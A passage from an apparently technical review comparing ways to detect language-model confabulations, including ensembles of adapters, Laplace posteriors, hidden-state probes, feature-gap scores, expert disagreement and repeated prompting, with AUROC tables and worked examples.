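| Credal score | 0.844 | 0.850 | 0.833 | 0.942 | 0.830 |

Closed-book TriviaQA is the most relevant column, since the model has to recall the answer or make one up. The credal score did best there. Both Laplace versions and the ensemble's entropy also did better than the two base-model scores. The ensemble's mutual information, the purest measure of disagreement in the table, came last.

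Small differences in that column may be due to chance. The adapters answered about 76% of these questions correctly, which leaves roughly 60 wrong answers, so each AUROC has a standard error of nearly 0.04. The credal score's lead of 0.110 over semantic entropy is larger than chance would easily explain, but chance could easily explain its lead of 0.041 over the Laplace posterior.

Semantic entropy probably scored near chance on the two multiple-choice sets because the answers are single letters, while its classifier was trained to judge whether one sentence entails another. A version that grouped identical letters reached 0.668 and 0.633, still well below the base model's plain entropy.

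The Laplace posterior depended heavily on its prior. In an earlier version of the study, a fixed prior made the noise 25 to 45 times as large as the adapter weights, and the sampled models became useless. Estimating the prior from the evidence also failed, because 200 examples gave no curvature in most directions. The researchers therefore matched the prior's width to the size of the trained weights. On TriviaQA with passages, the resulting posterior had an AUROC of 0.845 despite a calibration error of 43.5%, which shows that calibration can be a poor guide to detection.

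### Different models make different errors

The weight-space methods had an advantage unrelated to posteriors, because their adapters had trained on questions from the same dataset, while the single-model scores came from a base model that had not. Fine-tuning can teach a model the expected form of an answer and how often its guesses on such questions are right, and either could improve its entropy as a detector. The comparison doesn't include the entropy of a single fine-tuned adapter, so we can't tell how much of the rise from 0.729 to 0.792 or 0.777 comes from comparing weight settings. The Laplace posterior is built around only one adapter yet did at least as well as the entropy of five, which suggests that fine-tuning accounts for a good part of the rise.

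The methods also had different errors to find. The base-model scores tried to predict the base model's errors, the Laplace scores those of one adapter, and the ensemble scores those of the group. Suppose a base model gives 40 wrong answers. A detector ranks 25 of them above every right answer and is at chance on the other 15, so its AUROC is

$$\frac{25\times1+15\times0.5}{40}\approx0.81$$

With no change to the detector, its score is 1.0 if fine-tuning corrects the 15 difficult errors, but falls to 0.70 if fine-tuning corrects 15 of the easy ones instead.

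This problem affects accuracy at fixed coverage even more. Manchingal and colleagues report that their method is up to 19 points more accurate than semantic entropy when each system leaves a fifth of the questions unanswered. That figure comes from Gemma on TriviaQA with passages, where the credal system reached 91.5% and semantic entropy 72.5%. The base model's plain entropy reached only 71.0% on the same questions, although its AUROC of 0.850 matched the credal score's. Most of the 19 points must therefore come from better answers rather than better detection.

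Comparing scores based on the same adapters avoids both problems, because every score is applied to the same answers. The table shows the percentage of those answers that are correct on closed-book TriviaQA, before and after withholding the most uncertain fifth.

| Model | All questions | By mutual information | By ensemble entropy | By credal score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 77 | 79.5 | 85.0 | 86.5 |
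| Gemma-2-9B | 76 | 78.0 | 83.5 | 84.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 56 | 59.5 | 66.0 | 62.0 |

Total entropy was much more useful than mutual information for all three models. The credal score was slightly better than entropy for Llama and Gemma but worse for Qwen. On TriviaQA with passages, the ensemble's entropy did better than the credal score for all three models (94.0% against 92.0% for Llama, and 90.5% against 86.0% for Qwen). For Qwen on closed-book questions, semantic entropy from the base model also reached 62.0%, while the Kronecker-factored Laplace posterior reached only 55.5%.

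In free text, the credal score is based on the meaning of complete answers, while the ensemble's entropy and mutual information, which come from the same adapters, use only the first token. When Manchingal and colleagues computed the credal score from the first token too, its AUROC on closed-book TriviaQA with Gemma fell from 0.833 to 0.706, below ordinary entropy (0.777) and equal to mutual information. Grouping whole answers by meaning therefore seems to matter more than keeping the adapters' probabilities as a range. The study's table of detectors does not include an entropy over the same groups, which would be the natural comparison.

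The credal method also used far more compute. Generating and grouping its answers took 12 to 24 seconds per closed-book question, compared with two or three seconds for semantic entropy. Semantic entropy could have been computed from several times as many samples in the same time. The extra samples may not have closed the gap, but the study's results don't rule out that possibility.

Marking adds some noise to all these results. The marking program accepts a free-text answer if it contains the reference answer, forms part of it or shares enough words with it. This rule can accept wrong answers, much like the word-overlap marking that Janiak and colleagues criticized, and it also rejects good ones. Manchingal and colleagues inspected 40 CoQA cases in which a group of supposedly equivalent answers contained both accepted and rejected ones. In 31 of them, the mismatch came from wording, such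 as "Five" where the reference had "5".

### Answers the adapters agree on

The credal rule can also determine by itself when to answer. On closed-book TriviaQA, it gave a single answer to 32% of questions with Llama, 46% with Gemma and 24% with Qwen, and 95–96% of those answers were right. A suitable threshold on the ensemble's entropy might also give such high accuracy at low coverage. On CoQA, the rule's results lie on the curve produced by varying the ensemble's threshold, so the rule set a sensible cutoff but detected errors no better than the ensemble's entropy did.

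The rule can be far too cautious. On TriviaQA with passages, it committed to an answer on only 1–6% of questions, although the adapters' answers were right 76–86% of the time. The adapters formatted their answers differently, and the search left about 80% of the probability unexplored, so the rule rarely found an answer that was clearly ahead of the others.

### Corrupted inputs

Researchers can also test a detector by giving the model bad evidence. Manchingal and colleagues replaced the passage in CoQA and TriviaQA and the supporting fact in OpenBookQA. Closed-book TriviaQA and ARC-Challenge have no evidence to replace, so they changed the question and kept the answer side. In this test, AUROC measures how well a score separates corrupted inputs from intact ones. These are the results for Gemma.

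| Score | CoQA | TriviaQA, passage | TriviaQA, closed book | OpenBookQA | ARC-Challenge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base-model entropy | 0.739 | 0.568 | 0.495 | 0.538 | 0.472 |
| Semantic entropy (entailment) | 0.698 | 0.675 | 0.556 | 0.629 | 0.502 |
| Laplace, Kronecker factors | 0.827 | 0.694 | 0.597 | 0.642 | 0.512 |
| Ensemble entropy | 0.830 | 0.683 | 0.693 | 0.766 | 0.742 |
| Ensemble mutual information | 0.854 | 0.723 | 0.699 | 0.767 | 0.702 |
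| Credal score | 0.873 | 0.882 | 0.701 | 0.781 | 0.783 |

With one model, the credal score ranked first on every dataset, and the ensemble scores were well ahead of the base model's entropy. Results for the other models were less consistent. With Llama, the credal score led on CoQA at 0.867, but its 0.844 on TriviaQA was below semantic entropy and both Laplace versions. With Qwen, the ensemble's entropy was slightly ahead of the credal score on CoQA (0.797 to 0.793), and the ensemble's mutual information was clearly ahead of it on TriviaQA (0.836 to 0.791).

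A corrupted input does not always lead to a wrong answer. On CoQA, replacing the passage reduced the accuracy of Gemma's adapters from 78% to 12%, so detecting the corruption was nearly the same as detecting errors. On TriviaQA, accuracy fell only from 83% to 66%, because the adapters could often answer from memory. A detector that flagged every corrupted TriviaQA question as an error would be wrong about two thirds of them. Gemma's 0.882 on that dataset therefore measures how well the score detects bad evidence, not confabulations.

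After the change on CoQA, the commitment rule committed on 4–8% of questions, down from 31–48%. But only 22–33% of the answers it still committed to were right, so a wrong passage could still make all five adapters agree on a false answer.

### Why disagreement alone often did worse

Mutual information leaves out the average uncertainty of the individual weight settings. If that uncertainty also helps predict errors, removing it makes the detector worse. For example, suppose two questions each have two possible answers. On the first question, all five adapters give each answer a probability of 0.5. On the second, four adapters give one answer a probability of 0.95 and the fifth gives it 0.60. Mutual information is zero on the first question and positive on the second, so it ranks the second as more uncertain even though every adapter is more confident there.

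| Adapters' probabilities for the first answer | Total entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.693 | 0 |
| 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.95, 0.60 | 0.367 | 0.074 |

The averaged prediction for the first question is split evenly between two answers, while the one for the second clearly favours one answer. Total entropy therefore ranks the first question as more uncertain. Mutual information ranks the second as more uncertain, because it measures how much the adapters disagree. Adapters on one base model share its pretraining, so they are likely to be uncertain about the same questions. Even splits with little disagreement between adapters may therefore be common for facts that the model never learned.

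Wording is probably another cause. In one CoQA example, Llama was asked to name the food that families make for a festival. One adapter gave the lower-case token "special" a probability of 0.938, while another gave it only 0.029 because it put more probability on "Special". All five adapters judged the full answers to mean the same thing, but first-token mutual information counts this as strong disagreement. The difference in capitalization also distorts ordinary entropy, but entropy includes each adapter's own uncertainty as well, which may help offset the error.

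The Gemma results fit this explanation. On the three free-text tests, mutual information scored 0.060 to 0.083 below total entropy. On the multiple-choice sets, where every answer is a letter and capitalization hardly matters, the gap was only 0.003 on OpenBookQA and 0.019 on ARC-Challenge. Mutual information still did better in some free-text cases. For example, when Qwen declined the fifth of CoQA questions with the highest mutual information, its accuracy on the rest was 79.0%, against 74.3% when total entropy was used instead.

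Disagreement, measured by mutual information, separated corrupted from intact inputs better than total entropy in five of six cases, across the three models and the two datasets with replaced passages. Malinin and Gales found the same when they gave their translation models French input. Xiao and Wang may have found epistemic uncertainty the better guide for a similar reason, since captions and data descriptions are also wrong when they depart from their input. A trivia question answered from memory has no such input, and every adapter can respond to an unknown fact as it would to an ordinary question with several plausible answers.

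## How do probes on hidden states compare?

Weight-space methods and resampling run a large model several times to judge one answer, while a probe needs only the run that generated the answer. A probe is a small classifier that reads the model's hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer passes on for every token. Llama-3.1-8B has 32 layers, and each hidden state contains 4,096 numbers.

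### How a probe works

Building a probe takes three steps, and the fourth is using it:

1. Put a set of questions to the model and record the hidden state $h$ at one layer and one token of each answer.
2. Label each answer right or wrong.
3. Fit a vector $u$ and a constant $b$ so that this formula gives wrong answers a high probability and right answers a low one:

$$P(\text{wrong}\mid h)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u\cdot h+b)}}$$

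4. For a new answer, take the hidden state from the run that produced it and apply the formula.

For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe has 4,097 parameters and the model has 8 billion, so scoring an answer takes almost no computation beyond generating it. But the probe's formula contains no posterior or samples. The probe learns whatever pattern in the hidden states correlated with wrong answers in its training set, and that pattern may or may not be related to missing knowledge.

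A probe's performance depends heavily on which token's hidden state it uses. *HARISSA* (2026) compares probes on the hidden state just before the model starts to answer with probes on the state after it has finished. On MedQA, a set of medical exam questions, the AUROC was 0.63 before the answer and 0.83 after. On BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, it was 0.81 before and 0.92 after. A separate classifier given only the question did worse than the pre-answer probe on every task, so the pre-answer hidden state seems to reflect what this particular model can do, as well as how hard the question is in general.

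### Probes that predict semantic entropy

Correctness labels require someone to know the right answers. Kossen, Han and colleagues (2024), in *Semantic Entropy Probes*, avoided this by training the probe to predict semantic entropy instead. They computed the entropy from ten sampled answers to each training question and used a threshold to split the questions into high- and low-entropy groups. The probe then learned to predict a question's group from the hidden state of a single answer. It also worked, slightly less well, from the hidden state of the question's last token, before the model had written anything.

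The probes predicted whether semantic entropy was high or low with an AUROC of 0.7 to 0.95. To check that the probes were tracking the model's uncertainty, Kossen and colleagues added the source passage to TriviaQA questions. Llama-2-7B's accuracy rose from 26% to 78%, its semantic entropy fell from 1.84 to 0.50, and the probe's scores also fell, although it had not been trained on questions with passages. Probes also scored high on BioASQ, a biomedical dataset, but they could have done so by recognizing the type of question, since many BioASQ questions are yes-or-no and leave little room for answers with different meanings.

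Kossen and colleagues then used the probes to find wrong answers. On the question sets used for training, they did about as well as correctness probes, with average differences in AUROC between −0.020 and +0.028. On new question sets, they beat the correctness probes for every model, by 0.022 to 0.105. Computing the entropy directly from ten sampled answers worked better still. The two smallest leads, 0.022 and 0.062, came from one-sentence answers marked by GPT-4. The shorter answers were marked by word overlap, which may have contributed to the larger leads.

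Kossen and colleagues suggest that a correctness probe may learn which subjects the model is bad at, which doesn't help on other subjects, while semantic entropy is a property of the model itself. But even a perfect semantic entropy probe would miss errors that the model repeats across samples, because semantic entropy misses them too. A correctness probe could in principle detect these errors, because its labels mark those answers as wrong.

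### Probes for long answers

In the 2024 *Nature* study, a classifier on the final hidden state scored about 0.10 below semantic entropy, but in later work on long answers, probes scored higher. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag invented names, dates and citations while the model is still writing. They asked models for detailed answers on many subjects, then had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each entity and label it as supported or not. The probe scores every token, and each entity gets the highest score among its tokens because only some of them may be wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002". A second version, the LoRA probe, also trains an adapter on the model to make errors easier to detect.

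The table gives AUROCs. LongFact and HealthBench ask for long answers. The probes had no training examples from HealthBench or MATH.

| Test | Llama model | Token entropy | Semantic entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact | 8B | 0.742 | 0.719 | 0.854 | 0.894 |
| LongFact | 70B | 0.712 | 0.714 | 0.867 | 0.905 |
| HealthBench (medical) | 8B | 0.665 | 0.654 | 0.856 | 0.896 |
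| HealthBench (medical) | 70B | 0.647 | 0.604 | 0.873 | 0.906 |
| TriviaQA (short) | 8B | 0.938 | 0.910 | 0.918 | 0.965 |
| TriviaQA (short) | 70B | 0.842 | 0.810 | 0.948 | 0.983 |
| MATH | 8B | 0.782 | 0.852 | 0.845 | 0.885 |
| MATH | 70B | 0.689 | 0.793 | 0.864 | 0.875 |

The probes led by a wide margin on long answers, and the lead held on medical questions they were not trained on. But plain token entropy, which needs no training, beat the linear probe on short trivia answers from the smaller model.

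The long-answer results also favour the probes in one respect, because Claude labelled both the training and test data. In a check with planted errors, Claude caught 80.6% of them and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities. Obeso and colleagues also count an entity as hallucinated when the search finds too little information to decide. A probe could therefore gain some of its score by recognizing obscure entities, whether or not they are real.

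Answer length inflates the scores of many detectors on short answers, but it explains little here. *Max-pooling Network Revisited* (2026) uses the same project's expanded prompt set and labels whole answers instead of entities. Ranking the answers by length alone gave an AUC of 0.586 for the 8-billion-weight model and 0.517 for the 70-billion-weight model.

Even so, Obeso and colleagues do not consider their probes reliable enough for practical use. In long text, the best probes caught about 70% of invented entities while falsely flagging 10% of real ones. They also had Llama-3.3-70B stop and decline to answer whenever the probe's score for a token passed a threshold. Without the probe, the model attempted about 80% of the SimpleQA questions and got fewer than 30% of those right. With the probe, reducing its errors meaningfully also eliminated about half of its correct answers.

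### What a probe may be picking up

Obeso and colleagues found that probes work nearly as well on text from other models. When they passed one model's answers through another model and its probe, the AUROC was typically only 0.02 to 0.04 lower. *Grounding Probes* (2026) relies on this by reading the hidden states of a separate observer model instead of those of the model that wrote the text. A probe that reads a model's own uncertainty should work poorly on other models' text, so these probes may act more like fact-checkers that draw on what the observer learned. They can help to catch an invented birthday, but they do not measure how strongly the writing model's training data determined the date.

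A probe can also predict errors by recognizing hard questions. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) separates this from real error detection by comparing a right and a wrong answer to the same question. Early in the model's reasoning, hidden states added little predictive power beyond a measure of difficulty when the test mixed different questions. They still helped distinguish the right answer from the wrong one when the question was the same, so they contained information beyond difficulty.

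The highest probe scores need particular caution. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) reports AUROCs of at least 0.997 on HaluEval's questions, while no sampling method exceeded 0.55 on any of the paper's four benchmarks. ChatGPT wrote HaluEval's wrong answers in advance, so a probe can learn to recognize ChatGPT's style, and resampling the tested model reveals little about text it did not write. *PARALLAX* (2026) tries to separate real detection from such artefacts. Its individual detectors reached at least 0.91 on the HaluBench benchmark. On RAGTruth, where models had written the answers themselves, the results were still unstable with all 400 training examples.

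Several studies have had trouble with RAGTruth, which tests whether an answer stays faithful to a supplied text. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) found that 33 hand-designed features located errors better than hidden states did. Adding the hidden states to those features lowered the AUROC on Mistral-7B's answers from 0.770–0.833 to 0.748–0.793. A probe can also fail because it has too many inputs for its training set, so the paper goes too far in concluding that the hidden states do not encode the signal.

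Results on new subjects are just as mixed. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) found that linear probes and more elaborate detectors performed close to chance outside their training data, even on similar question-answering tasks. *Cross-Layer Attention Probing for Fine-Grained Hallucination Detection* (2025) reports better transfer from a probe that reads all the layers together. *Generalizable Probes for Detecting Factual Correctness in LLMs* (2026) found that small non-linear probes trained only on TriviaQA beat conventional ones in five of six tests on two other sets of short factual questions. Obeso and colleagues found that answer length was a larger obstacle. On long answers, probes trained on short answers scored about 0.10 lower than probes trained on long ones.

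### Feature gaps

Two methods use hidden states and related signals to estimate epistemic uncertainty without a posterior over weights. The first is for questions that come with a passage. Bakman, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Uncertainty as Feature Gaps*, start from the true distribution of the next token, $P^*$, and compare the model's distribution $P$ with it:

$$-\sum_y P^*(y)\ln P(y)=\underbrace{H[P^*]}_{\text{aleatoric}}+\underbrace{\mathrm{KL}(P^*\,\|\,P)}_{\text{epistemic}}$$

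Suppose a question has two equally good answers and the model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. The aleatoric part is then 0.69 nats and the epistemic part is 0.51 nats. Unlike mutual information, this definition measures how far one model is from the truth, so a confidently wrong model has high epistemic uncertainty.

Nobody knows $P^*$, so Bakman and colleagues replace it with the same model under an ideal prompt. Both versions then have the same output matrix $W$, and the epistemic part has an upper bound that depends on their last hidden states, $h^*$ and $h$:

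$$\mathrm{KL}\leq 2\,\|W\|\,\|h^*-h\|$$

The ideal hidden state is unknown too. Bakman and colleagues assume that three features account for most of the gap between it and the model's actual hidden state: whether the model is honest, relies on the passage and understands it. To find the direction for honesty, they run the model on the same answers with the instructions "be honest" and "be a liar", subtract the hidden states and keep the main direction of the differences. For reliance on the passage, they contrast an instruction to use the passage with one to use the model's own knowledge. For comprehension, they compare runs with and without the right answer added to the passage. The score is a weighted sum of the three features.

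The method used 256 labelled answers to find the directions, choose a layer for each and fit the three weights. The sampling methods used five answers per question. The table gives AUROCs for these methods and for a standard hidden-state probe trained on the same number of labels.

| Model | Questions about | Semantic entropy | Best sampling method | Standard probe | Feature gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
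| Llama-3.1-8B | scientific papers | 0.672 | 0.719 | 0.747 | 0.753 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Wikipedia passages | 0.690 | 0.717 | 0.728 | 0.780 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | stories | 0.723 | 0.752 | 0.675 | 0.740 |
| Mistral-7B | scientific papers | 0.696 | 0.713 | 0.691 | 0.759 |
| Mistral-7B | Wikipedia passages | 0.689 | 0.719 | 0.733 | 0.714 |
| Mistral-7B | stories | 0.751 | 0.763 | 0.713 | 0.651 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | scientific papers | 0.671 | 0.674 | 0.752 | 0.733 |
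| Qwen2.5-7B | Wikipedia passages | 0.651 | 0.675 | 0.762 | 0.761 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | stories | 0.695 | 0.701 | 0.688 | 0.707 |

Feature gaps beat semantic entropy in eight of the nine tests, the best sampling method in six, and the standard probe in five. Bakman and colleagues report that feature gaps transfer better than the probe to other datasets. They attribute the method's failure on stories with Mistral to texts that exceed the model's context window, as 13.3% of the samples did.

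The method needs more labels than the paper suggests. Bakman and colleagues also report a prediction–rejection ratio, which is 0 for rejecting answers at random and 1 for rejecting them perfectly. With 64 labels instead of 256, this ratio on scientific papers fell from 0.60 to 0.38 for Mistral and from 0.59 to 0.41 for Qwen. Both of the lower ratios were below that of perplexity, which needs no labels.

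The bound only loosely supports the claim that the score measures epistemic uncertainty. A large distance between hidden states allows the epistemic part to be large but doesn't guarantee it, and the score's three weights come from training on correctness. In practice, the method is a probe with three carefully chosen inputs. The ideal prompt also works better when the answer is in a supplied passage than when the model must recall it. If the model's weights don't contain the botanist's birthday, a general instruction can't supply it, so the model would lack the answer with or without the ideal prompt, and the gap could be close to zero.

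### Disagreement among experts

The second method is for mixture-of-experts models, whose router picks a few experts for each token. Fonseca and colleagues reasoned that these experts might disagree about unfamiliar content, much as the members of an ensemble do. Their detector, InnerExpert, measures the similarity between the active experts' outputs:

$$\phi=\sum_{i,j}g_ig_j\cos(e_i,e_j)$$

Here $e_i$ is the output of expert $i$ and $g_i$ is the weight the router gives it. A low $\phi$ means the experts disagree. InnerExpert combines $\phi$ with the router's entropy, measures of how evenly the model uses its experts, and standard signals from hidden states and attention. A trained classifier turns these into a score for each token.

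Fonseca and colleagues tested two models, OLMoE with 7 billion weights and Gemma 4 with 26 billion. The training questions came from news quizzes of 2024 and 2025, and another language model labelled the answers. The test sets included quizzes from the first half of 2026. These are average AUROCs for whole answers on five datasets:

| Signal | OLMoE | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Expert similarity | 0.397 | 0.717 |
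| Router entropy | 0.565 | 0.327 |
| Semantic entropy, five samples | 0.770 | 0.584 |
| HaluNet (trained, no expert signals) | 0.851 | 0.901 |
| InnerExpert, best classifier | 0.882 | 0.912 |

Disagreement among experts is an unreliable signal by itself. A score well below 0.5 means the relationship is reversed, and for both expert similarity and router entropy, the direction changes from one model to the other. The full classifier works well, but it outperforms HaluNet, a trained detector that does not use the experts, by only 0.031 and 0.011.

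Some of the trained classifier's lead over untrained methods comes from learning whether a high score signals a right or a wrong answer. On OLMoE, perplexity scored 0.172, so the answers it rated most doubtful were usually right. Reversing perplexity's ranking would raise the score to 0.828. On the NQ-Open questions, the reversed ranking would score 0.949, above the best classifier's 0.926. This suggests that a simple surface feature separates many of OLMoE's right and wrong answers.

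The comparison with an ensemble is also weak in theory. Each member of an ensemble is a complete network that answers the question. Experts train together and divide the work, so their outputs can differ because they perform different functions. Fonseca and colleagues take the link to epistemic uncertainty from a study of image segmentation, and no one has shown that it holds for facts in a language model.

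### Where the signal appears

Information can be lost between a model's hidden states and its token probabilities, and again between those probabilities and the meaning of its answer. Liang, Ceccatelli and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is Uncertainty Observed?*, measured how much this matters for predicting correctness. They started with a classifier that used the meanings of 20 sampled answers, then added token probabilities, hidden states and finally the separate contributions of the network's components, such as its attention heads. The table shows the AUROC after each addition for the instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. PopQA contains factual questions about people and things, many of them obscure.

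| Signals | TriviaQA, Qwen | TriviaQA, Llama | PopQA, Qwen | PopQA, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meanings of samples | 0.871 | 0.882 | 0.922 | 0.893 |
| + token probabilities | 0.884 | 0.894 | 0.929 | 0.899 |
| + hidden states | 0.908 | 0.899 | 0.965 | 0.907 |
| + component outputs | 0.910 | 0.900 | 0.960 | 0.913 |

The sampled meanings already contained most of the usable signal. Hidden states added 0.024 and 0.036 for Qwen but less than 0.01 for Llama, and they helped most with confident errors. On MMLU's multiple-choice questions, the additions made almost no difference. Every row includes the 20 samples, so the experiment measures what hidden states add to sampling, not how well a probe would do alone.

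The study does not specify which layer to probe. Kossen and colleagues found that later layers worked best for very short answers, but middle layers were often best for full sentences, perhaps because the last layers are mainly used to choose the next word. Obeso and colleagues placed their probes 95% of the way through the network.

### Practical requirements

The table compares what each approach needs, based on typical choices in the studies. Every approach also needs some labelled answers to set a threshold with a known error rate.

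| | Correctness probe | Semantic entropy probe | Adapter posterior or ensemble | Resampling one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training labels | 256 to about 25,000 marked answers | none, but ten samples per training question | right answers for fine-tuning | none |
| Runs per answer | 1 | 1, or only the question | usually 3 to 10 | usually 5 to 20, plus grouping |
| Access | hidden states | hidden states | weights, to train or change them | text |
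| Effect on the answers | none, unless it trains an adapter | none | can change them | none |
| New subjects | often much worse | better in the 2024 tests | should become less certain, but often stays overconfident | no training set to depart from |

Running time can grow more slowly than the number of weight settings sampled. With two samples, *Bayesian-LoRA* took about 1.5 times as long as an ordinary adapter, and with four it took 2.8 times as long. Single-run detectors can also be slow. Collecting and scoring the expert signals for InnerExpert roughly tripled the time needed to write an answer.

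The approaches also fail differently on new subjects. A probe keeps applying the pattern it learned, and users can't tell from its score when that pattern no longer holds. A posterior should widen on new subjects, but the adapters fine-tuned on elementary science were still overconfident on college chemistry.

A search found no experiment that tested a weight posterior and a hidden-state probe on the same model and questions, so it is unknown which approach finds more wrong answers. Liang and colleagues survey both kinds of method but do not test a weight posterior. Scores from separate papers can't show which approach is better, because the models, their errors and the way answers are marked all differ.

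The closest comparison does not include a posterior over network weights. In *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026) had models decide before answering whether they could solve a problem. They scored the decisions by macro F1, the average of the F1 scores for the two possible decisions. On mathematics with Qwen3-4B, semantic entropy over five answers reached 0.75, and a model trained by reinforcement learning to judge itself reached 0.80. In a separate set of runs, a probe that used only the question reached 0.71, an ordinary LoRA adapter 0.62 and the self-judging model 0.85. The probe had a harder task than semantic entropy because it had no answers to use.

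A fair test would have every detector score the same answers, for example those of a single fine-tuned adapter. The probe would read that adapter's hidden states, and the disagreement-based detector would use the other adapters. Both would train on the same labelled questions, and the test would include subjects those questions do not cover.

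## Can weight uncertainty tell missing knowledge from ambiguity and confident error?

A detector can flag a doubtful answer without identifying the cause of the doubt, and the right response depends on that cause. *Why Don't You Know?* (Goloburda and colleagues, 2026) points out that a system that lacks a fact should decline to answer or look the fact up, while a system given an unclear question should ask what the user means. A confident error needs correction from outside, because the model's outputs contain no sign of doubt. Weight-space methods look well suited to sorting these cases, because they separate disagreement between different settings of the weights from the uncertainty within each setting.

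### Four cases

Suppose a question has two candidate answers and the software compares the model's predictions under many weight settings. If the model knows the fact, every setting gives the right answer a probability of 0.99. If both answers are good, every setting gives each of them 0.5. If the model lacks the fact, half the settings might give 0.99 to one guess and the other half give 0.99 to the other. If the model holds a false belief, every setting gives the wrong answer 0.99.

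The table gives the scores in nats. Semantic entropy is estimated from many samples of a single setting. The table also includes a harder version of the missing-fact case, in which every setting has learned the same spread of plausible guesses.

| Case | Predictive entropy | Mutual information | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known fact | 0.056 | 0 | 0.056 |
| Two good answers | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
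| Missing fact, different guesses | 0.693 | 0.637 | 0.056 |
| Missing fact, same spread of guesses | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |
| False belief | 0.056 | 0 | 0.056 |

The false belief has the same scores as the known fact. In both cases, the weight settings agree and each is nearly certain, so entropy is 0.056 and mutual information is zero. Any threshold low enough to catch the false belief would also flag every known fact, and adding more settings that had learned the same falsehood would not help. Separating the two cases requires other information, such as a web search or the labelled answers used to train a correctness probe.

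Weight-space methods work best when different settings of the weights make different guesses. Sampling repeatedly from one setting would miss this case, but mutual information distinguishes it from all the others. If the settings share the same spread of guesses, however, they don't disagree, and missing knowledge looks the same as a question with two good answers.

### Why separate settings can learn the same guesses

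Pretraining pushes models towards roughly the same spread of guesses. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the actual text. Suppose a model must predict birthdays it has never seen, and all 365 dates are equally common. A weight setting that spreads probability evenly over the dates has an average loss of $\ln 365$, or 5.9 nats. One that puts 0.98 on an arbitrary date and spreads the rest evenly has an average loss of 9.8 nats. Training therefore favours weight settings that match the overall distribution of birthdays, and these will all give roughly the same probabilities.

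In *Distinguishing the Knowable from the Unknowable with Language Models*, Ahdritz, Qin and colleagues (2024) produced both kinds of uncertainty in a small experiment. They trained a model with about 100 million weights on questions made of random bits, each with a one-bit answer. They drew the answer to some questions once and kept it fixed, but drew a new answer to the others every time. The first bit of each question showed whether its answer was fixed. In their examples, the trained model gave the two possible answers about equal probability for both types of question, so its uncertainty did not distinguish questions with a fixed answer to learn from those without one.

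Later training can turn a spread of guesses into one confident guess. Most benchmarks give no credit for admitting ignorance, so a model scores best by always giving its most probable answer, even if that answer's probability is only 0.4%. A model trained to maximize such scores could learn to answer 3 July every time without learning anything about the botanist. Models from different pretraining runs might settle on different dates, but adapters on one base model start with the same slight preference and may all settle on the same date.

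Kalai and colleagues (2025) propose stating a confidence threshold $t$ in the instructions and deducting $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. With a threshold of 0.75, a wrong answer loses three points. A guess that is right with probability $p$ earns $p-3(1-p)$ points on average, which is positive only if $p$ is above 0.75, so declining becomes the better choice for an unknown birthday. This scoring would make models more likely to decline when they lack the answer, but it would not help with confident errors, because a model with high confidence in a wrong answer would still give it.

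### Finding knowable tokens with a larger model

Ahdritz and colleagues also looked for a difference in real text. They assumed that a larger model is a better guide to what can be known, and built a test in three steps:

1. Find tokens about which a small model is uncertain, for example those where its entropy is between 2 and 3 bits.
2. Run a larger model on the same text. If its entropy is close to zero, label the token knowable. If its entropy is also between 2 and 3 bits, label the token unknowable.
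3. Train a probe to predict the label from the small model's hidden states alone.

Tokens with different labels had similar entropy under the small model, so a detector based on that entropy was close to chance, with an AUROC of 0.54. A linear probe on the 7-billion-weight LLaMA model, using labels from a 30-billion-weight model, reached 0.94 on new Wikipedia articles. Without further training, the same probe reached 0.88 on a question-and-answer site, 0.82 on code and 0.79 on European Parliament proceedings. Hidden states can therefore contain information about the source of uncertainty that the amount of uncertainty does not reveal.

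The main test left out tokens for which the larger model was only moderately uncertain. When the researchers included them and used the 65-billion-weight model for the labels, accuracy fell from about 85% to 75%.

Missing knowledge can also be mislabeled as ambiguity, which matters for detecting confabulation. If neither model knows the botanist's birthday, both will be uncertain and the date will count as unknowable, just like the next word of a sentence that could continue in many ways. This mistake is more likely for rarer facts. The test also excludes confident errors because it starts from tokens about which the small model is uncertain.

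### Repeated prompting

A model's reaction to a suggested answer might also show why it is uncertain. In the experiment with random bits, Ahdritz and colleagues added a copy of the question with a suggested answer to the prompt. This made the model more likely to give the suggested answer, right or wrong, if the question had a fixed answer, but had no effect if the answer was random each time.

They tried the same idea on ordinary text, without any training. For each of the small model's top candidates for the next token, they placed a copy of the text completed with that candidate before the original and ran the model again. A sharp fall in entropy suggested that the model was copying and therefore lacked a fact. This test had an AUROC of 0.61 to 0.71 on LLaMA models, compared with 0.52 to 0.56 for entropy alone. Without a marker that presented the copy as a separate document, the score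 fell from 0.68 to 0.56. On the Pythia models, the test scored only 0.53 to 0.54.

Abbasi-Yadkori, Kuzborskij and colleagues (2024), in *To Believe or Not to Believe Your LLM*, apply the idea to whole answers. They put the model's earlier answers into the prompt, ask the question again and measure how far the answers depend on each other:

$$I(Y_1;Y_2\mid x)=\mathrm{KL}\big(P(Y_1,Y_2\mid x)\,\|\,P(Y_1\mid x)\,P(Y_2\mid x)\big)$$

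$Y_1$ and $Y_2$ are successive answers. The score is the mutual information between these two answers, rather than between an answer and the weights, so the method needs only one model. Suppose the model gives 3 July and 15 June equal probability, but repeats whichever date the prompt suggests with probability 0.9. The score is then 0.37 nats. If a question has two good answers and suggesting one doesn't change the model's probabilities, the score is zero.

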